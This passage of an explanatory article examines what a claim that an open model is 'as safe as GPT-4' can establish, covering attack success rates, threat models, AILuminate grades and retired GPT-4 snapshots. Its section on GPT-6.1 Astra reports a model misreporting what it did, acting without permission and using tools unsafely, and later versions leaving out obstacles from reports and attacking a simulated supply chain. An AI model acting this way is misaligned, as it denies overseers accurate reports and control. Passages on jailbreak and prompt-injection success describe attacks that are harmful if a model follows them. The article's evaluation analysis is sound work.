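# Comparing a fine-tuned open model's safety with GPT-4: what the comparison does and does not establish

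## Open models, GPT-4 and the meaning of "as safe as GPT-4"

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer sets by training it. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send prompts and receive answers. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, is one of these closed, or "proprietary", models. Other developers publish the weights of their models, called open-weight or "open" models, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and change them. Since 2023, developers and testers of open models have often described the models' safety by comparing them with GPT-4 or one of its successors.

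NTIA (2024), the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, says open-weight models let small companies, researchers, nonprofits and individuals build on earlier work. But it also notes that once the weights are released, the developer can neither withdraw access nor moderate what people do with the model. Removing the files from a distribution site such as Hugging Face achieves little, because people who already have them can pass them on. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a decentralised file-sharing protocol.

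### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, about two trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) for Meta's Llama 2. The resulting model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller, selected set of data, to turn it into an assistant and teach it which requests to decline.

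*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained the chat version of its model to give safer answers. Annotators first wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, along with the safe answers they wanted, and Meta trained the model on these pairs. After a few thousand pairs, Meta switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compared several answers to the same provocative prompt and picked the safest. Meta used their choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers, and then trained the chat model to produce answers that score well. When asked for a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars, an early version wrote one, while the version after safety training declined and explained why.

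Over-refusal, or false refusal, means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an example in which an early GPT-4 would not tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes. To correct both over-refusal and harmful answers, OpenAI had GPT-4 itself grade answers against a written rubric, with categories for refusals in the desired style, evasive or rambling refusals, disallowed content, and safe answers that do not refuse. Training then rewarded refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Meta found over-refusal in only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but far more often in a set of 210 borderline prompts that only look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". The rate rose as Meta added safety data.

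All of this is stored in the weights, and anyone who fine-tunes an open model changes them again. A company that trains one on its customer-service records may weaken the refusals without intending to. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes in its review of the evidence that anyone can also remove them deliberately at little cost.

### What a safety test measures

In most safety tests, the tester sends a fixed list of prompts to the model, a judge labels each response, and the tester reports a rate. The judge may be a person, a rule that searches for phrases such as "I cannot", or another language model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), for example, tests fine-tuned models on the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, a public test set, and reports the share that each model fulfilled.

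Some tests ask for harmful help outright. Others wrap the request in a jailbreak, a prompt written to make the model answer what it would otherwise refuse. The usual score is then the attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a notation for it that reduces, in the simplest case of one attempt per request, to

ASR = [J(R₁, P₁) + … + J(Rₙ, Pₙ)] / n

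where P₁ to Pₙ are the harmful requests, R₁ to Rₙ the model's responses, and J the judge, which returns 1 if the response counts as a success for the attacker and 0 if it does not. Sixty successes on 400 requests make an ASR of 15%. The formula contains the judge's labels, while the tester wants to know what an ideal adjudicator with a precise definition of harm would have decided. Chouldechova and her co-authors keep the two apart because many studies never write the definition down. Most jailbreak studies, they observe, simply equate safety with refusal, an equation that other researchers increasingly question.

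A response that does not refuse may still be useless to a criminal, and a fine-tuned model sometimes produces text too incoherent to help anyone. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples of such incoherent answers, on which the safety labels are unreliable. It also scores fine-tuned versions of a small Llama model with two different judges, one that checks for harmful content and one that checks for compliance with the request. A "safety score" is hard to interpret if the report doesn't say which of these it measured.

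The choice of prompts matters at least as much. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, the safety document for a model released in February 2025, includes GPT-4o for comparison. GPT-4o avoided unsafe output on 98% of the standard set of disallowed requests and 83% of a harder set. It answered only 71% of the harmless requests in the standard evaluation. A claim that a model is "as safe as GPT-4o" could refer to either the 98% or the 83%, and a model that refused every request would score higher than both.

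Testers also have to decide what counts as the model. Refusals trained into the weights are model-level safeguards. Filters on incoming prompts, classifiers that check outgoing text, and account monitoring are system-level safeguards that the operator adds around the model. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports that its models had more violations and fewer refusals alone than with Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that developers now deliberately combine such layers, but that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still get past safeguards about half the time. Someone who downloads only the weights gets the model-level safeguards and has to add any system-level ones themselves.

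### Safe, secure, and secure code

People use "safe" and "secure" for several different properties. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) criticizes technical and policy writers for using the terms interchangeably. It proposes to reserve "safety" for failures without malice, such as bugs and misjudged objectives, and "security" for deliberate attempts to subvert a system. Testers use the words differently. A user who asks for a scam email has bad intentions, yet nearly everyone counts the model's refusal as a matter of safety. When comparing models, it is more practical to ask what each test measures.

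Refusing a user's harmful requests and resisting subversion need separate tests, because a model can do much better on one than on the other. In subversion, an attacker tries to turn the model, or a product built on it, against its own user or operator, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page that the model will read. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as an agent, a program that carries out tasks with software tools. Direct attacks, in which the user gives the harmful instruction, succeeded 70.0% of the time, while indirect attacks, which reach the agent through the material it works with, succeeded 32.8% of the time.

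A model that refuses every harmful request can still introduce security vulnerabilities into the code it writes. For example, a developer with honest intentions might ask for a login page and get one that an intruder can later break into. OpenAI lists the risk of such vulnerabilities among GPT-4's limitations.

### How GPT-4 became the yardstick

OpenAI published GPT-4 with safety figures that were all relative to its predecessor, GPT-3.5. It claimed progress over that older model but did not claim to have met a fixed standard. According to the technical report, GPT-4 was 82% less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content and followed company policy on sensitive requests, such as those about medical advice or self-harm, 29% more often. On RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of prompts, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5. The best-known of these figures,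 the 82%, is easy to misread because it gives only the relative reduction, which could mean a fall from 50% to 9% or from 5% to 0.9%. OpenAI's product page attributes it to "our internal evaluations". The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-4*, called the results the company's best so far "though far from perfect", and the technical report acknowledged that jailbreaks still worked.

Open models were being compared with OpenAI's within weeks of GPT-4's release. Vicuna, an open chatbot, appeared in March 2023 under a title claiming that it impressed GPT-4 with 90% of ChatGPT's quality. The claim was about general quality, not safety in particular. *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) includes the title in its reference list.

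Meta's Llama 2 paper of July 2023 compared the safety of Llama 2-Chat with that of rival models, including ChatGPT, with some care. Touvron and colleagues assembled 1,351 single prompts and 623 longer conversations designed to draw out unsafe answers. Three raters scored each response from 1 (severe violation) to 5 (no violation and very helpful), and a response counted as a violation if at least two of them gave it a 1 or 2. Llama 2-Chat's violation rate was comparable to or lower than those of its rivals, and Meta concluded that its models "may be a suitable substitute for closed-source models".

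The ChatGPT model rated in Meta's human evaluations was gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a version of the older GPT-3.5, not GPT-4. Meta used GPT-4 as an automated judge in a separate comparison of Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT, in which the latest Llama 2-Chat had a win rate above 60%. The paper therefore supports a claim of rough parity with one version of GPT-3.5 on Meta's prompts, but no claim about parity with GPT-4.

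Meta warned that the content standards behind the ratings were likely to favour Llama 2-Chat. The paper contains two further reasons for caution. Falcon, another open model, had a violation rate close to that of one Llama 2-Chat model, largely because its answers were only a sentence or two long, which left little room for harm but also made them less useful. Meta also ran ChatGPT with the same system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) as Llama 2-Chat. In a side test of overall answer quality, removing that prompt from ChatGPT raised Llama 2-Chat's win rate from 36% to 44%.

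A month later, *Do-Not-Answer* (2023) directly compared GPT-4 with five other models on 939 risky prompts, with three annotators agreeing on which responses were harmful. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave 3 harmful responses, ChatGPT 14, Claude 16 and GPT-4 23, while two other open models, Vicuna and ChatGLM2, gave 52 and 85. A small open model was therefore safer than GPT-4 on this test, though the paper notes that it may have achieved this by being less helpful. GPT-4 gave harmful responses to about 2.4% of the prompts, so the comparison with Llama 2 was between two models that rarely failed on them.

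Researchers compare open models with GPT-4 for practical reasons. Readers know GPT-4 and have some sense of how it behaves, but a score of 0.93 on an unfamiliar test means little to them. Anyone with an account can also send the same prompts to OpenAI's API and to a downloaded model, and have both sets of results within a day. The most important reason is that there is no agreed failure rate below which a language model counts as safe, in the way that a building code sets the load a floor must bear. *AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang, Vanschoren and many co-authors, 2025) introduces version 1.0 of a shared risk benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. A shared benchmark makes scores easier to compare, but someone must still decide what score is good enough, and it is tempting to accept any model that does no worse than a widely used one.

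This answer is weaker than it looks, because proprietary models differ so much among themselves. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested models that direct a care robot and found a median violation rate of 72.8% for 46 open-weight models and 23.7% for 26 proprietary ones. But the rate was 93.3% for gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, a later version of the "ChatGPT" family that Meta had used as its reference, so an open model could match it and still be among the worst in the study.

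### A sample claim

Suppose a company downloads an open model with eight billion parameters (another word for weights), fine-tunes it and announces that the new model is "as safe as GPT-4." A customer who wanted to check this claim would first have to ask the company several questions, even though it sounds like a test result.

- Which GPT-4 does it mean? The name covers the model of March 2023, later versions and, in loose usage, GPT-4o, some of them since retired. The company may also have compared its bare model with a hosted service that has safeguards of its own.
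- Which harms did it test? Good results on fraud do not carry over to medical advice. Llama 2-Chat, for one, had relatively more violations in the category of unqualified advice than in the others.
- Who is the attacker? It could be a user who asks once in plain words, someone with ten attempts at a jailbreak, or someone who has the weights and can retrain them. Only the last of these has no counterpart among GPT-4's ordinary users.
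- Who or what judged the answers, and did the judge look for harmful content or for any failure to refuse?
- How much worse may the model be and still count as "as safe"? GPT-4 gave 23 harmful responses to the 939 prompts of Do-Not-Answer. The company might accept 25 from its own model, or 40, but it has to choose the number before it sees the result.

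## Stating the claim so that a test can settle it

To check the company's claim, a tester needs a quantity to estimate, such as the share of a certain kind of request that draws a harmful answer. "As safe as GPT-4" doesn't specify one. Chouldechova and colleagues explain the problem by analogy with a clinical trial. Researchers randomly assign patients to standard care or a new treatment, and after three years 40% of the patients on standard care and 65% of those on the new treatment are alive. Nobody can dispute the descriptive claim that, within the trial, a larger share of patients survived on the new treatment. A doctor deciding what to prescribe needs an inferential claim about patients outside the trial, for whom the two percentages are only estimates. Calling the treatment "superior" is an evaluative claim, which also depends on whether three-year survival is the right thing to measure.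 Someone might reasonably ask about side effects, cost and access too.

A vendor that reports two test scores and concludes that its model is "as safe" as GPT-4 has jumped from a descriptive claim about the scores to an evaluative claim about safety.

### What the test is supposed to estimate

In computer security, a threat model is a statement of who the attackers are, what they want and what means they have. Chouldechova and her co-authors adapt the idea to jailbreak tests and give it three parts: a success criterion, a distribution of harmful goals, and the conditions of the attack.

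The success criterion is the definition of harm that an ideal adjudicator would apply. It has to be both precise and relevant to safety. Defining a harmful response as any response containing the word "hibiscus" would meet only the first requirement. For the company's model, a usable criterion might be that the response gives practical help in defrauding someone.

The distribution of goals is the population of harmful requests that the test prompts are supposed to represent, and it can determine which model appears safer. Suppose the company's model complies with 1% of harmful requests about fraud and 9% of those about self-harm, while GPT-4 complies with 3% of each. On a test with equal numbers of both, the company's model complies with 5% of requests, which is worse than GPT-4's 3%. If nine out of ten requests concern fraud, the same model complies with only 1.8% and appears safer than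 GPT-4.

The conditions cover everything else that affects the outcome, including the system prompt, the attacker's knowledge and resources, and the number of attempts. If a model complies with a request with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it complies at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in ten attempts, 63% in a hundred, and 98% in 392. The figure of 392 attempts comes from a real comparison. Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model and a rival method on 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new method got 392 responses per request and a scoring model picked the most promising one, while the rival got only one response.

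Chouldechova and her co-authors also tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the 160 plain requests from a large evaluation by Chu and colleagues, with no jailbreak. Chu and colleagues had found that 31% of these requests succeeded with a single response each. Chouldechova and her co-authors got 83% with fifty responses each, at a sampling setting they chose themselves. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original evaluation had reached 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a good part of the jailbreaks' apparent power may have come from the number of tries.

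Once all three parts are in place, the quantity can be written down:

α = Pr[s(R, P) = 1]

Here the request P comes from the chosen distribution, the model gives its response R under the chosen conditions, and the success criterion s replaces the judge J. The attack success rate from a test is an estimate of α. The company can now claim that its model's α exceeds GPT-4's by no more than a stated margin. For example, it might say, "When customers of an English-language shopping assistant ask for help with fraud, once and in plain words, our model gives practical help at most one percentage point more often than GPT-4o (2024-05-13) does. Both models run with the same system prompt and without outside filters." Unlike the original claim, this is one that a test could show to be false.

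### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing attack success rates. One, which they call conceptual coherence, is that comparing the two underlying quantities must make sense even if both are known exactly. If the researchers in the clinical trial had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on standard care, the comparison would have been invalid however many patients they enrolled. Jailbreak studies often do the equivalent, as in the case of 392 responses against one. A company makes the same mistake if it tests its own model with one attempt per request and copies GPT-4's score from a paper that allowed ten.

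The other requirement is measurement validity, which means that the score has to be a sound estimate of what it is meant to measure. Poorly chosen prompts can make the score invalid. The 160 "harmful" requests from Chu and colleagues include one for tips on using adult dating apps, which hardly any provider forbids. Chouldechova and her co-authors reviewed the ten requests about political activities and judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, would be borderline in seven and would not be a violation in two. Yet Chu and colleagues had concluded from this category that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 broke OpenAI's ban more than 80% of the time. On such a test, an open model could look safer than GPT-4 just by refusing to discuss dating apps or elections. The judge can also make the comparison invalid if it makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on the other's.

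Confidence intervals do not solve either problem, because they only describe sampling error. If the prompts do not fit the claim, a larger test makes the estimate more precise but still does not test the claim.

Some useful testing falls outside these demanding standards. A tester who finds a single prompt that makes a model give dangerous help has learned something important without calculating a rate, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt such work. They also limit their framework to attacks through prompts. Testing attacks that retrain an open model's weights requires a different set-up, so a comparison can meet both requirements and still omit the attacker who matters most for an open model.

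### Four claims that need different evidence

When the company says its model is "as safe as GPT-4", it could mean that the model scored better on a particular test. To support this claim, the company needs to give both scores and describe the test. The claim would still be true even if the test was bad.

It could mean that its model is no worse than GPT-4 within a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest shortfall that one agrees in advance to treat as "no worse". This is a claim about a whole population of requests, so the prompts have to represent that population, both requirements for comparing rates apply, and the test has to be large enough for the margin. Distinguishing a rate of 2% from one of 3% takes many more prompts than distinguishing 2% from 20%.

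A customer is more likely to want assurance that the model is safe enough for a stated use, such as answering questions in an online shop. That claim does not involve GPT-4. Testing it requires estimates of how many harmful requests will arrive, how much damage a harmful answer could do, and what share filters or staff will catch, as well as a limit on the remaining harm that someone is prepared to defend.

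Finally, the company could mean that releasing its model adds no risk beyond what already exists. Testing that claim means comparing the world with the release to the world without it. Models that people can already download may matter more to this comparison than GPT-4 does, because GPT-4 runs on its developer's servers.

A favourable comparison with GPT-4 doesn't show that a model is safe enough for a stated use. If GPT-4 complied with 2% of harmful requests and the candidate model with 1%, the candidate would have half GPT-4's rate but would still give 10,000 harmful answers per million such requests.

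Whether a 1% failure rate on harmful requests is tolerable depends on facts that no comparison of models contains. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a service with 100 million requests a day receives 100,000 harmful ones and gives 1,000 harmful answers. At the same rates, a homework helper with 50,000 requests a day gives one harmful answer every two days. The kind of harm matters too, since a thousand answers encouraging self-harm are much worse than a thousand tasteless jokes. An average can also hide where the failures are. On a test with twelve equally large categories, a model that fails on 12% of the prompts in one category and none in the others has a 1% failure rate overall. If that category is self-harm, the 1% average is no reason to think the model is safe for a teenage support line.

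Being less safe than GPT-4 also doesn't make a model unsuitable for a particular use. A model that complies with harmful requests twice as often as GPT-4 may be adequate for five accountants who use it to sort invoices.

### Grades with a reference built in

Some testing schemes grade a system partly by comparing it with another. The most developed is AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark. Mattson and colleagues designed its overall grade for people without technical training who decide whether to release, buy or permit a system. A judge made up of several models labels each response as violating or not, and the score S is the percentage of violating responses. Dividing S by a reference system's score gives a ratio, S*, which determines every grade except the highest.

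| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | S of at most 0.1%, whatever the reference scores |
| Very Good | S* of at most 0.5 |
| Good | S* between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | S* from 1.5 to just under 3 |
| Poor | S* of 3 or more |

To set AILuminate's reference score, MLCommons picks the two "accessible" systems that do best on the benchmark. Accessible systems are those with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. The worse of the two scores becomes the reference, both overall and for each hazard category. AILuminate therefore measures large proprietary models against small open ones, which reverses the usual comparison.

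In June 2026 MLCommons listed Safety v1.0 as the current safety benchmark, with twelve hazard categories and 12,000 hidden prompts per language for the official test, although TechBullion's *MLCommons Enhances AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* reports that the consortium used the label v1.1 when it added French. MLCommons also lists a draft jailbreak benchmark, v0.5, which measures how far a model's safety falls under attack compared with its own ordinary behaviour. Most people would rather deploy a model that goes from 1% harmful responses to 10% under attack than one that goes from 20% to 25%, but the first does worse on this measure because it loses nine percentage points and the second loses five.

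Grading relative to a reference helps a buyer who is going to deploy some chatbot anyway and has to choose among the models that exist. With a fixed limit, by contrast, someone has to justify the limit, and if it is too strict, every model fails and the grade doesn't help the buyer choose. No system met AILuminate's limit for Excellent at launch. A reference made of current models also becomes stricter automatically as small open models improve. Mattson and colleagues see another advantage, which is that they expect much of their judge's error to cancel out in the ratio. They tuned the judge to miss as few violations as possible, so it often flags harmless responses, both from the model being graded and from the reference.

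Some of the judge's error cancels when the same judge scores both models, but a shared error can still distort the grade. Suppose a model's true violation rate is 1% and the reference model's is 2%, which gives a ratio of 0.5 and a grade of Very Good. If the judge wrongly flags about 2% of harmless responses from each, the measured rates become roughly 3% and 4%, the ratio rises to 0.75, and the grade drops to Good. The grade of Excellent doesn't depend on a reference model, so none of the error cancels. On 12,000 prompts, Excellent allows 12 violating responses, but a judge that wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless responses would flag about 24 from a model that made no violations.

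A more basic objection is that the grade doesn't show how often a model violates the standard. If the reference violates it on 2% of prompts, a Good model does so on 1% to 3%. If the reference does so on 10%, the range for Good is 5% to 15%. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes Good as a competitive level of safety given the present state of the art, which is accurate but doesn't mean the level is acceptable. Because of how the reference is chosen, at least two small open models will always earn a Good or better, however badly they do. The company's own eight-billion-parameter model is small enough to qualify, and if it were the second-best of its class, MLCommons would have graded it against its own score.

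A grade can also change while the model stays the same. A model with 3% violating responses is Good against a reference at 2.5% and Poor once the reference has improved to 1%. Standards should rise as the reference improves, but a customer who reads an old grade may not know what the reference scored at the time. MLCommons's publicity rules address part of this problem by requiring anyone who advertises a grade to state the language, the benchmark's full name and version, the system, and the date they looked up the result. A company announcing parity with GPT-4 could reasonably follow the same rules, but it should also state the reference's score, which the rules don't require.

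MLCommons has been open about these limits. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reported that MLCommons had cautioned at the launch that the grades are relative, not an absolute measure of safety. Mattson and colleagues warn that an expert attacker who adapts to a particular model would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe responses, and that the uncertainty in a result can span several grades. The benchmark's threat model covers a user who asks once, using prompts that MLCommons commissioned. That is a narrow basis for answering "should I permit use of this system?", the question the designers want the grade to help answer.

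### The newest model as the standard

Promising to match whatever the leading developer has most recently built is a weak way for a company to avoid an outdated reference, as events at OpenAI show. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

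The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, published in Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more inclined to continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The new model was more capable and less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task gets hard. Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within the user's limits. A developer's newest model can therefore be more capable but less safe than the one before, so a safety reference that is updated to the newest frontier model can get worse.

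OpenAI had a standard and held to it, which may be reassuring, but outsiders can make little use of that standard. The Journal's account gives no figure for it, and nobody could apply it to an open model without knowing the tests and the limits. The failures also concerned the model's conduct as an agent, so a test that counts refusals of harmful requests, the usual basis for calling an open model "as safe as GPT-4", would have missed them.

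It is also not always clear which of two frontier models is safer. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls that model the company's most aligned. It cites a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 48% of cases when run without the public product's safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. But the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks on a simulated software supply chain, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both findings may be correct, because the two tests gave the models different tasks under different conditions. Anyone who wanted to use the safer of the two as a reference would first have to specify a threat model.

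OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says the company had scrapped the earlier update to establish stronger safeguards. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the safety findings from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI also found that the model had become less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted what it refuses, which thezvi thinks repaired part of the damage. An open model that fell just short of OpenAI's latest model on honest reporting in October could therefore have matched the latest one in November without any change to its weights.

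## Choosing and fixing the reference model

A company that chooses GPT-4 over the newest model still has to specify the version, because readers of a paper that gives only "GPT-4" have to guess which one was tested. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of models it has withdrawn or plans to withdraw, includes five dated versions of GPT-4 and its variant GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-4o came in three more. Each is a snapshot, a version that should stay fixed. The API also accepts undated names, or aliases, which OpenAI can point at a different snapshot at any time. In 2026 the alias "gpt-4" pointed to gpt-4-0613, the snapshot of June 2023.

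### What to record

Besides the snapshot, a tester should record the date and method of access, the system prompt, the sampling settings, and any filters the provider is known to apply.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* that the model behind an alias can change a great deal in two months. In their tests, one language model plays a user sliding into delusion or conspiracy theories, and graders score the chatbot's replies for harmful behaviour, such as treating a delusion as true, and helpful behaviour, such as suggesting outside support. An earlier benchmark that used the same method found that in August 2025 the model behind gpt-5-chat-latest showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful. By October, the proportions for the same alias had roughly reversed. The comparison uses 14 opening prompts and an automated grader, so the factor of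 ten is only approximate.

A dated snapshot ought to keep the reference model fixed, but outsiders can't inspect the weights to check. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) warn in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* that providers may silently update a model without changing its name, or redirect requests to another model. The date of access therefore belongs in the record even when the snapshot is dated.

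The access route matters because ChatGPT and the API can behave differently with what OpenAI presents as the same model, so testing GPT-4o through the API does not test what ChatGPT users got. Kirgis and colleagues had research assistants copy whole conversations into the ChatGPT website by hand, then ran the same scenarios through the API. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction, so testers cannot apply a standard correction. Kirgis and colleagues point to layers the website may add, including moderation filters, a system prompt, and a router that passes sensitive conversations to a reasoning model.

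Sampling settings include the temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, and the maximum length of a response. Many recent models also have a reasoning setting, which controls whether the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model answered much like one trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training data was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew, so two testers using different reasoning settings could reach opposite conclusions about this model without either making a mistake.

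A usable record might read: "gpt-4o-2024-11-20, OpenAI's API, 3 to 5 December 2026, no system prompt, temperature 0, at most 1,000 tokens, one response per request, provider's default filters on." The candidate model needs the same kind of record.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known evidence that GPT-4's safety scores depend on the version is now mostly of historical interest. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The researchers wrote 100 sensitive questions that a model is not supposed to answer directly and labelled the responses by hand. They asked the questions with the default system prompt at a temperature of 0.1, then repeated them inside a popular jailbreak.

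| Share of questions answered directly | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain question | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4, with jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, plain question | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, with jailbreak | 100% | 96% |

An open model that answered 10% of the plain questions would have had half GPT-4's March rate and twice its June rate. GPT-3.5 also answered fewer of the plain questions than GPT-4 in March but more in June. GPT-3.5's rise was six questions and may be due to chance, but GPT-4's two drops are too large to be chance.

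Most of the public attention went to a different claim, that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics and programming. The blog post *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* criticized the method behind it. In the mathematics test, the model had to say whether a number was prime, and all the numbers were prime. The critics tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March snapshot almost always guessed "prime" and the June one "composite", and that neither did the division. The programming test failed any code with extra text around it and did not check whether the code was correct.

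Chen and colleagues answered part of this in a revised version of the paper. They added composite numbers and still found that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. But they drew from all composites in the range, many of them even and easy to recognize, while the critics had removed every number with a factor below 30. This difference probably explains some of the disagreement. The critics were right about programming. Once Chen and colleagues stripped out the extra text, the June snapshot passed 70% of the tests, compared with 52% for the March one.

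The critics argued more broadly that a change in behaviour is not a loss of capability. Fine-tuning can alter how a model responds to a prompt without changing what it can do. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou, a co-author of the study, said it was very difficult to say in general whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse. These points don't undermine the safety figures, because a refusal rate measures behaviour, but the figures are limited by the small number of questions and the use of only one jailbreak.

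### Which versions still answer in December 2026

Nobody can run that study again because OpenAI shut down the March 2023 snapshot in March 2026. It scheduled the June 2023 snapshot to shut down in October. The table lists the shutdown dates for OpenAI's API.

| Version | Shutdown date in OpenAI's API | Available in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0314 | 26 March 2026 | No |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 26 March 2026 | No |
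| gpt-4-0613 | 23 October 2026 | No |
| gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 23 October 2026 | No |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | 17 February 2026 | No |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 23 October 2026 | No |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 14 January 2027 | Yes |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14 January 2027 | Yes |

The remaining snapshot, gpt-4-1106-preview, appears twice in OpenAI's list, once with the March date and once with the October date, and is no longer available in either case. The two snapshots of GPT-4o that are still available will soon be shut down too. OpenAI announced their retirement on 14 October 2026, with three months' notice, although it promises on the same page at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. GPT-4.1, a separate model despite its name, will be retired on the same day. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated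 capacity after a shutdown, but a customer who only wants to check a vendor's claim is unlikely to do so.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT much earlier. According to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, it was available in ordinary chats until 13 February 2026 and in business and education customers' customized chatbots until 3 April.

Microsoft sets its own retirement dates for the OpenAI models it sells through its Azure cloud. As of June 2026, it planned to retire all three GPT-4o snapshots on 1 October, and its schedule did not list the original GPT-4. An anonymous adviser on Microsoft's help forum, replying to Patel (2026), *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*, wrote that the two older snapshots would end sooner for "Standard" deployments, on 31 March, and on 1 October for other types. Customers who had fine-tuned gpt-4o-2024-08-06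 on Azure can use the result until October 2027, but a fine-tuned version is not what other people mean by "GPT-4o". Microsoft has a separate schedule for government customers, who can use GPT-4.1 until October 2027.

Access can also end for some people before others. Once Microsoft deprecates a model, only subscriptions that have already deployed that version can keep using it, so an independent tester with a new account can't check a result that the original tester could still reproduce.

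The sample claim about a shopping assistant used GPT-4o (2024-05-13) as its reference model. The claim was precise enough to test, but since 23 October nobody has been able to run the GPT-4o half of the test through OpenAI's standard API.

### What retirement does to replication

*When the Model Retires* (2026) points out that a researcher cannot keep an old version of a hosted model and run it years later, as they could with ordinary software, because every request fails from the shutdown date on.

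Wolfrath and colleagues measured how often model retirement affects medical research. They collected 8,931 mentions of specific models from the abstracts of 5,242 papers, and GPT-4 was the most common. In 42% of cases, the provider had retired the model by the time of publication or was due to retire it within two years. Their own study is also affected, because they used gpt-4o-2024-08-06 to identify the model names and OpenAI will shut down that snapshot in January.

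Retirement is only one obstacle to reproducing results. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) started from 69 software-engineering articles that used OpenAI's services and reproduced two, both only in part, largely because of problems that also affect other research in the field. But once a model is retired, researchers can't rerun it to correct other mistakes. An early version of *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) described models from DeepSeek and Zhipu as structurally inaccessible. The authors later suspected that the models had reasoned for longer than the test software's time limit, but the provider had withdrawn them by then, and the authors could not reproduce the failure.

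A tester can save every prompt and response, as Chen and colleagues did. Later researchers can then apply a better judge to GPT-4's old answers and run a new candidate on the same prompts. But the saved answers don't show how GPT-4 would have responded to new prompts, more attempts or a new jailbreak. Anyone with a long series of results against GPT-4o should also run GPT-4o and its successor on the same prompts before 14 January, so that the old scores can be compared with the new ones.

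### Which models serve as references now

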